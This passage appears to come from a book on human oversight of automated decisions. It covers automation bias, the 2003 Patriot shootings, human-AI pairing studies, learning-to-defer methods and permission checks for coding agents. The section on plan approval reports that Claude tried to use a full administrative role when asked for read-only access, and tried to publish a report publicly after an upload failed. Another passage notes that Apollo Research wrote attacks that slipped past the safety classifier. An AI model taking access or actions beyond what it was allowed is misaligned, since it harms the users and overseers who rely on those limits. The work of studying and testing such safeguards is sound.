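People can also rely too much on a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Despite evidence to the contrary, they may follow its wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because it raised no alarm (an error of omission).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. They had to do a tracking task while watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Half had a computer that also monitored the gauges and gave them instructions. The computer was very reliable but sometimes missed an event or gave wrong advice, while the gauges were always correct and in full view.

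When the computer missed an event, people using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for people who had only the gauges. When the computer gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, people followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they had the authority to overrule it and had been told during training that the gauges were accurate.

These figures cover only the events on which the computer failed. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the same research programme, adds that people with the aid did modestly better on the other events. Suppose the aid improves performance by 5 percentage points on ordinary events and worsens it by 38 points on the events it misses. If all events matter equally, the aid improves performance overall as long as it misses fewer than about 12 per cent of them. In a cockpit, events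 don't matter equally, and the one a computer misses may be the unusual one that matters most.

Professionals as well as briefly trained students made the error of trusting a computer too much. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had already found it among airline pilots who normally flew aircraft with computerised displays. In one scenario the display falsely reported an engine fire that no other instrument supported, and every pilot shut down the engine. Afterwards they said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and some remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots to begin with.

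People who follow wrong advice may have skipped the other instruments, looked at them and dismissed the readings, or looked without taking the readings in. Requiring operators to check a second gauge addresses only the first problem.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, found the same pattern among radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts their accuracy at roughly 80 per cent when the suggestion was correct and between 20 and 45 per cent when it was wrong, with the smallest drop among the most experienced. Part of that drop reflects help from the correct suggestions, so it overstates how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs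 less carefully, and judged them less well, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Organisations can build automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over contradictory information, into their training and procedures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to organisations as well as individuals. The American Patriot air defence system, which killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq, is a well-documented case.

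Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait while a Patriot battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), when the aircraft began to descend, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

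The board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types used worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

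In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so doing nothing would have spared the Tornado. But a Patriot battery needed no launch order from its crew on 2 April, when it mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former US defence official Paul Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and an officer ordered them to "ready" as a precaution. This allowed the computer to fire without an order to engage.

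A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack. In this campaign, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles and nine real ones. A crew that trusted every report would have been wrong most of the time.

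The task force recommended more operator involvement and control. The crew that fired on the Tornado already had control in the strict sense, since a person had to launch the missile. Their only other evidence for telling an aircraft from a missile was an electronic query, which failed. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was close to zero, and an extra approval button would not have raised it. Better communications or a narrower definition of the threat might have. Accident inquiries are limited evidence of how well people use the final say, because they don't cover the cases where an operator correctly held fire.

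### Rejecting good advice

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied why people refuse a statistical model's forecasts. They later showed that people accept such forecasts more readily if they can adjust them. In the 2015 study, participants used application records to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first saw a model's predictions and how each turned out, while others did not. Everyone then chose whether their bonus should depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

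People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The model made errors, as any model of students' careers must, and seeing them seems to have reduced trust in the model more than seeing a person's errors reduced trust in the person. Avoiding the model cost participants money. The choice covered a whole series of forecasts, so the experiment shows which forecaster people preferred overall, but not how they treat advice on a single case, where they might have a good reason to disagree with it.

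In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists received AI predictions case by case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, because they gave the AI too little weight and treated its reading as independent of their own. Two readings of the same X-ray can share a mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings.

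Radiologists in one experiment followed bad advice, while those in another discounted good advice. A reviewer who can't reliably tell good advice from bad will make both errors, whatever her average level of trust, so aiming for a moderate level of trust would not solve the problem.

### When a pair beats both partners

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out what has to happen for a pair to beat both its members, a result they call synergy. They compare what the person would have decided alone, what the machine advised and what the pair finally decided. Suppose the pair always keeps an answer on which both agree. Only the disagreements then matter. Take 1,000 cases in which both are right in 780 and both wrong in 40:

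| Person alone | Machine | Final decision | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | corrective overriding | 30 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental adherence | 30 |
| wrong | right | right | correct adherence | 100 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental overriding | 20 |

The machine alone is right in 900 cases and the person alone in 840. The pair is right in 780 + 30 + 100 = 910. It beats the machine because corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones, 30 to 20, and it beats the person because correct adherence outnumbers detrimental adherence, 100 to 30. Both conditions are necessary for the pair to do better than either alone, and with the agreement rule they are also sufficient.

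The person in the example shows strong automation bias, giving up half of her correct answers when the machine disagrees, yet the pair still comes out ahead. Campagner and colleagues likewise found, in seven clinical case studies, that synergy could survive automation bias provided that people and machines made different errors. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which a machine's large advantage leads people to correct it less often, which prevents synergy.

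### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers used Hedges' g to compare results measured in different ways, such as accuracy in one study and quality scores in another. Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results.

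| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Results differed significantly between decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, such as a text or picture. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, however, too few to establish a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI doing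 the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

How well the pair did depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. One set of experiments in the review kept the screen, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. In telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. For pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

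Another possible reason is that the same skill in checking answers adds more when the program is weak. If the program in the doctor example got only 600 scans right instead of 900, and she still rejected 40 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones, she would correct 96 wrong answers and spoil 12 right ones, raising the total to 684. That is a gain of 84, compared with six with the stronger program.

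Comparing the pair with its better partner is a little harsh. When two partners are equally able, one will score higher by luck, and using that score as the standard makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. Organisations also often have to choose a partner before they know which is better. Neither point is likely to explain a g of −0.54.

### Confirmation and dispute

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, unlike in the full set. Later designs may have been better, or the result may only be less certain because it rests on fewer studies.

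Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the figures. Their October 2026 dataset has 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from that review. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results cover the second comparison, because most experimenters had not tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, so extraction errors may remain, but reversing the main result would take many errors in the same direction.

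Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, accept the figures of the 2024 review but dispute what they show about people. In the typical experiment, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback. Few people could learn when to trust an AI under those conditions.

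In the reanalysis, studies that explained the AI's answers but gave no feedback had an effect size (g) of −0.31. Studies that gave both had a g of 0.3, but that estimate is based on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The argument is a good reason to run such experiments, but not yet to expect that feedback will turn losses into gains, particularly at work, where the correct answer may arrive months later or never.

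### Professionals advised by language models

Many of the participants in these reviews were students or people recruited online. Several recent trials have tested doctors with language models instead.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between November 2023 and April 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about treatment and further tests, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores did not differ significantly from GPT-4's own, so there was no sign that they improved on the model's answers.

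In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and discussed the differences. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the model gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using conventional sources. The model alone scored 90 per cent, but neither its lead over the clinicians who used it nor the difference between the two orders was statistically significant.

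Those trials left the model's mistakes to chance, but Qazi and colleagues inserted them deliberately in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, to receive GPT-4o advice on six cases that was either sound throughout or contained errors in three. Average scores were about 85 per cent with sound advice and 73 per cent with the flawed set. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on each of the others by about 23 points. The doctors' training had not prevented this harm. A model that is wrong half the time is unrealistic, but doctors should find its errors easier to notice than occasional ones.

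*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a larger study, covering 39,849 visits to 15 working clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o and others did not. Like ATTENDING, the tool was a critic. It read the clinician's notes at certain points and interrupted only if it found a serious problem. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. The clinic company ran the study with OpenAI, which made the model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

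Checking a machine's work also takes time, and people may misjudge how much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks for which they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. All these models are now old. Better models give better advice, but as the doctor's arithmetic shows, reviewers then have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that they could wrongly overrule.

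### What makes an override useful

The strongest reason to override a good machine is having information it lacks. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Without such information, a reviewer can add little. Lehner's aid is right 70 per cent of the time. A user might accept 70 per cent of its good advice and 30 per cent of its bad advice, and have enough time to decide the rejected cases with her usual 60 per cent accuracy. If her successes are unrelated to the aid's, the pair is right 74 per cent of the time. If she can solve only cases that the aid also solves, the pair is right 67 per cent of the time, less often than the aid alone.

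In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for such private knowledge among advisers at Georgia State University. A program flagged students at risk of dropping out, and advisers decided how to respond. In a randomised trial of 1,037 students, the six-year graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher among those in the advising scheme. The researchers compared students whose records an algorithm could not tell apart. If those who received a certain kind of help later did differently from the others, the adviser may have chosen them for reasons not in the records.

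Five of the 20 kinds of help passed this test, and they made up about two-thirds of the help given. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, family circumstances and career plans. But the test can only rule out expert targeting, not prove it, because the help itself might have caused the difference. The university was the only one of eleven in the wider trial to show significant benefits, so advisers elsewhere may have had less to add, or fewer chances to add it.

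Reviewers' private knowledge is of little use if they don't have time to apply it. If haste cut the doctor's accuracy on rejected scans from 60 to 40 per cent, her review would lower the number of right answers from 900 to 889 instead of raising it to 906. Schechtman and colleagues cite research by Snyder and others in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly. This may be sensible, since rushed overrides are often bad, but an organisation that counts on human review should allow more than 30 seconds for it.

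Feedback lets a reviewer learn which of her suspicions to trust. It has to cover the recommendations she accepted as well as those she overrode, but outcomes are often unavailable. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. In such cases, knowing something about how the machine works may partly make up for the missing feedback. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of an expert system greatly improved its users' performance.

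A reviewer also needs the authority to act on what she knows. In Woods's double bind, she is responsible for the outcome but is penalised more for an error if she has overridden the system, which makes her more reluctant to override. A little reluctance can help. The doctor who rejects 5 per cent of right answers would do slightly better at 2 per cent, and writing a short reason for each override might get her there. If the penalty is so heavy that a reviewer never overrides, her review adds nothing, though her employer still pays her salary.

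The number of overrides doesn't show which of these is happening. The doctor who gets 906 answers right overrides the program 85 times, and the one who gets 888 right overrides it 130 times. A manager who saw only the override counts might praise the second doctor for her independence. To tell which doctor does better, the hospital would have to find out what was really on a sample of the scans, including some on which the doctor and the program agreed.

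## Learning models and software agents: labelling, deferral and approval (2010 to 2026)

As machine learning spread in the 2010s, much of people's work moved from the moment of decision to the earlier stage of training the model. For example, some doctors labelled the old scans from which a program learned, and others later reviewed its readings of new scans. The Oregon admissions committee had a role similar to that of the labellers, since its past ratings supplied the weights for Dawes's bootstrapped model.

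### Labelling, correcting and teaching

Labels are expensive when a specialist has to supply them. In active learning, the program chooses which examples the specialist labels, usually those it is least certain about. Suppose a packing plant has colour readings for 1,000 pieces of fruit and wants to find the reading above which fruit is ripe. A worker cuts open the fruit with the middle reading. If it is ripe, so is everything above it, and only the lower half remains in doubt. The worker then tests the middle of that half, and so on. Ten fruit chosen this way are enough to find the cutoff, whereas cutting open ten at random would leave about 170 in doubt on average.

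Real categories overlap, so the savings are usually smaller. One wrong label can also send this search into the wrong half, and examples that are hard for a program to classify are often hard for people too. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object that active learning assumes people like working as efficient labelling machines. In active learning, as in MYCIN, the program controls the questions. But a doctor using MYCIN received advice about her own patient at the end, while a labeller may never see the decisions her answers influence.

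In interactive machine learning, the person sees what the program has learned so far and chooses what to correct. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen built an early example in 2003. The user painted over a few parts of a picture to show the program what to look for, such as a hand, and the program marked everything else it classified as a hand. The user then painted over the mistakes and checked the new result. This resembles a what-if session at Westinghouse, but it produces a program that will later classify pictures without the user.

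Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft made the case for machine teaching in 2017. They argued that too few people knew how to build a model, and that better tools for the people who teach models would help more than better learning algorithms. They wanted these teachers to work like programmers, who break a problem into parts and keep track of versions. To teach a program to recognise letters of complaint, for example, someone might first teach it to recognise a product, a fault and a request for a refund. MYCIN's knowledge engineers also broke expertise into pieces, but they wrote rules that a doctor could read and correct one at a time. A teacher who supplies examples can't be sure what the program will learn from them.

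For some tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, there is no single right answer to use as a label, but people can compare two replies and pick the better one. A common method gives each reply a score s and assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Developers fit a scoring model to many such choices and then train a chatbot to write replies that score highly. The scoring model is a bootstrapped judge, like Goldberg's models of psychologists. But those models rated patients who already existed, while a chatbot in training keeps producing new replies. Some may score well for reasons the human judges would not endorse, such as sheer length.

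### Passing a case to a person

A trained model does not have to decide every case. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-reading machine should refuse to answer. If each refusal carries the same fixed penalty, the machine should answer only when its chance of error is below that penalty. The rule does not account for who will handle the refused case or how well.

Learning to defer does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a model and an expert together make the fewest errors if the model passes on every case where its expected error is higher than the expert's. Asking the expert also takes up her time. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests adding a fixed charge to the expert's error, which in its simplest form gives the rule:

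defer if model's expected error > person's expected error + cost of asking

Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about a case, the person has a 15 per cent chance, and asking her costs 3 points. A point here is a one percentage point increase in the chance of error, so if a wrong answer costs $100, 3 points are $3 of her time. Her total is 18, which is below 20, so the model should pass the case on. This saves 2 points, or $2, on average. The answer depends on both partners, as two other cases show:

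| Case | Model's error | Person's error | Person's error plus cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 20% | 15% | 18% | person |
| Easy for the model | 4% | 6% | 9% | model |
| Hard for both | 40% | 38% | 41% | model |

In the last case the model is not far from guessing, but the person is hardly better, so the rule leaves the case with the model. A rule that sent the person every case where the model's chance of error exceeded 18 per cent would have sent this one too. A hospital might prefer that, because a doctor who is equally unsure can order another test. The deferral rule includes only errors and the cost of asking, so it would need another term to account for the option of further tests.

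Mozannar and Sontag also change how the model learns by adding "defer" to its possible answers. Training rewards the model for the correct label and, if the expert judged that example correctly, for deferring as well. This matters most for a model too simple to learn everything. Suppose most scans show adults, and the expert reads these well but often misreads children's scans. A simple model trained alone would concentrate on adults and duplicate what the expert already does well. If it also learned from the expert's past judgments, it could concentrate on children's scans.

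Such training requires a sample of the expert's decisions, which takes up her time. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues therefore use active learning to learn where the expert makes mistakes while asking her as few questions as possible (*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, 2022).

In learning to defer, the model selects which cases go to a person, who has the final say on them, and nobody reviews the others. Mozannar and Sontag mention moderation on Facebook, where an algorithm handles posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. The Oregon committee could have divided its work in a similar way by letting a formula reject the weakest applicants, but the formula's cutoff did not depend on how often the committee was wrong about such applicants.

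### When the estimates are wrong

In the worked example, deferring is better by only 2 points. If the person is wrong 18 per cent of the time, her total rises to 21 and deferring is worse by 1 point. An organisation can easily underestimate her error rate if it measures it on ordinary cases, because the model sends her the difficult ones.

An overconfident model causes a less visible problem. If it estimates its own error at 10 per cent when the true figure is 20, it keeps the case and nobody checks the answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that needs an expert's review to learn whether a language model's answer was right. If the first few reviews happen to go well, the system may stop asking for them and lose the evidence that would correct its estimate. A bank has the same problem when it rejects a loan applicant and never learns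 whether the applicant would have repaid.

Their remedy is to act on a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy and raise it as reviews accumulate. Under their formula, for a run of 1,000 queries, three right answers out of three give an estimate of about 5 per cent, and 80 out of 100 give about 60 per cent. The system therefore asks experts often at first, and stops asking about a kind of answer only after they have confirmed many answers of that kind. The method assumes that the experts are always right, but fallible experts would make some wrong corrections.

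### A busy or tired reviewer

The penalty for asking a person also changes during the day. Suppose the reviewer finishes a case every two minutes on average, and each minute of delay loses 0.1 points. A case that joins a queue behind ten others is finished after about 22 minutes, which loses 2.2 points, more than the 2 points that deferral would have gained. The case also delays any that arrive after it. The model should therefore decide the case itself, even though the person would make fewer errors on it.

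Saketos and colleagues include the wait for an expert in their rule. When experts were slow, their system did much better than one that ignored the queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) proposes a similar rule for content moderation, where the numbers of posts and available moderators both fluctuate. The system compares the likely harm of relying on the model's judgment of a post with the congestion that sending it for review would add.

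People's accuracy changes too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was about 83 per cent in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning. In the worked example, deferral stops being worthwhile once the person's error rises from 15 to 17 per cent. A model that has learned only the person's average error will keep deferring beyond that point.

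Mou and colleagues built a system that takes account of the time and the person's recent results. They tested it on the stored answers of three people who had each labelled 200 small pictures, and whose accuracy changed as they worked. Compared with a fixed deferral rule, it raised overall accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could easily be due to chance. It also improved diagnoses from chest X-rays in a test with a simulated radiologist. The researchers exaggerated the radiologist's decline in performance to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't show how much the system would help in a hospital.

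Deferral can itself cause the fatigue. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, against a typical workload of 50. In their model, each case sent to an expert adds to her workload and, after a short warm-up, makes her less accurate on later cases. The program learns to send her the cases where her judgement helps most, within limits on the share she receives. The experts in this study were also simulated, and they did not recover within a session.

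These systems resemble adaptive automation. The version Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested gave people extra work to keep them alert, whereas a fatigue-aware model gives a tired person less. The model may then fail to detect that she has recovered, since it learns about her accuracy only from the cases it sends her. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the records of her accuracy to monitor her, and say she should still be able to override the model when it takes over more cases.

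### Which partner is in the loop?

In all these arrangements the model controls the process, and people supply labels, corrections or answers to the cases it passes on. Natarajan and colleagues reserve the name "human-in-the-loop" for such systems. They call a system "AI-in-the-loop" when a person makes the decision with help from AI, and argue that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are of this second type.

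One of their examples is a program that decides which videos to recommend, though people can correct it. In the other, a doctor is about to prescribe oral steroids to a diabetic patient with an injured knee. A program warns her about the diabetes, and she may change the prescription or answer that the pain is more urgent. She would be treating the patient even without the program.

Natarajan and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" in almost the opposite sense to Hobbs and Li. Under Hobbs and Li's definition, a drug-dispensing machine that waited for a doctor's approval would be human-in-the-loop, but Natarajan and colleagues would call it AI-in-the-loop if the doctor controlled the treatment.

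The distinction affects how systems should be evaluated. Accuracy is a reasonable first measure of a program that makes decisions itself. If a doctor decides, a more accurate program may change nothing, because she ignores it or because it is right mainly about cases she would have got right anyway. Natarajan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to remove the AI, or parts of it, and measure the effect on the goal of the whole system, such as patients' health. The Nairobi trial came close to this, unlike the blinded evaluation of MYCIN.

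The sources of error differ too. A system that learns from people must estimate how credible they are, and some may mislead it on purpose. When a person makes the decision, designers also have to consider how she interprets the output, including her tendency to trust advice that confirms what she already believes.

Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems can be hard to tell apart, even in the examples Natarajan and colleagues give. They class fraud detection as a task to automate, with AI flagging suspicious transactions and people confirming them. But if no account is frozen until somebody confirms the fraud, a person makes the final decision to freeze it, and the system looks like AI-in-the-loop. The program's decision is final only for the transactions it doesn't flag. Natarajan and colleagues partly allow for this by describing the two types as nested. For example, a program can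 control a well-defined task, such as checking whether two drugs interact, within a diagnosis that a doctor controls.

### Permission prompts

Software agents again involve a person at the moment of action. An agent may spend hours editing files, running commands and sending messages to reach a goal the user has set. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user's permission by default before writing any file or running any command. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this meant users could not start a large task and walk away.

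Requiring a user's approval before a software agent runs a command is management by consent. A pilot using a flight computer approves one of a few familiar actions, but an agent can compose any command, so its user may have to read unfamiliar code to know what she is approving.

Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if 3 per cent of commands were bad. But many users have stopped reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and about 48 per cent of command-line users have set rules that in effect allow almost any command.

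Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They gave the same commands to an automatic check, a separate program that classifies each action as safe or risky. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

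| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the old concern that people stop reading routine requests for consent.

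The testers were not risking their own code, so developers working on a company's live systems may well do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it does not report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment. Still, the gap is so large that correcting for these problems would be unlikely to reverse it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose the setting themselves and the two groups may have been doing different work.

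In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual subscribers and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The check resembles the automatic railway guards that Fitts and his co-authors admired, except that it makes an estimate, which can be wrong, instead of enforcing a fixed rule. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, wrote attacks to get past the check, which missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

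### Approving a plan

An agent can also present a plan before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Users may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each is in plain language. But they often reject a plan only to ask for a different one, as the fire chief did with RADAR-X, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

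RADAR-X could also prove that the chief's alternative broke one of its rules, because it had an explicit model of every action. An agent built on a language model has no such model, and approving its plan doesn't determine which commands it will run. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The automatic check stopped both attempts. A user asked to approve the plan "set up billing access" or "upload the report" would have had no reason to object.

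### Interruptions and questions

With automatic approval, a user can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026, when asking permission was still the default. New users gave full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between stops.)

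Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up earlier, and they probably attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17 per cent). Such interruptions show that users are steering the work, but are poor evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

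This is supervisory control, and close to management by exception. But unlike the computer at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent usually doesn't wait for a veto, so a user who sees it delete a file can only stop what it does next. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its service for outside developers are irreversible, or two in every 250.

The agent can also stop and ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of the stops that Anthropic classified, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. These questions serve the same purpose as asking in Horvitz's rule or deferral in a learned model. A designer can inspect and change the threshold in those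 systems, whereas a language model asks because training has made a question likely at that point. Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessarily or fail to stop when it should. A user who waits for questions will also miss the problems the agent doesn't detect, which is the error of omission in automation bias.

Across that wider service, about 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. Claude itself classified the actions and sometimes found a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that most agents in regular use were simple and worked under human supervision.

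### Long tasks and many agents

People still intervene often in long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on programming agents that the company's research staff use. An automatic classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per staff session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

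OpenAI's figure shows that most successful long tasks were joint work, but it doesn't show that they would have failed without help. A person might intervene to rescue a task or because she has changed her mind. This looks like an engaged system, since person and program both revise the work. But the agent may do several hours' work between interventions, and the person then has to reconstruct what it has done before she can judge it. People in Endsley and Kiris's experiment had a similar difficulty after a much shorter time with full automation.

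A person who runs several agents at once has less time to supervise each one. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. Had they spent all their time watching, they could have given each hour of an agent's work about 19 minutes of attention. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about companies that use the automatic check, Vorwerck (2026) calls human review of every command a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is planning at that level.

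## Legal duties to keep a human in the decision (1978 to 2026)

Since 1978, first in France and later across the European Union, laws have restricted decisions about people that a computer makes alone. A European bank therefore has less freedom in how it turns down a loan than a software company has in choosing how many of its AI agents' commands a person should review.

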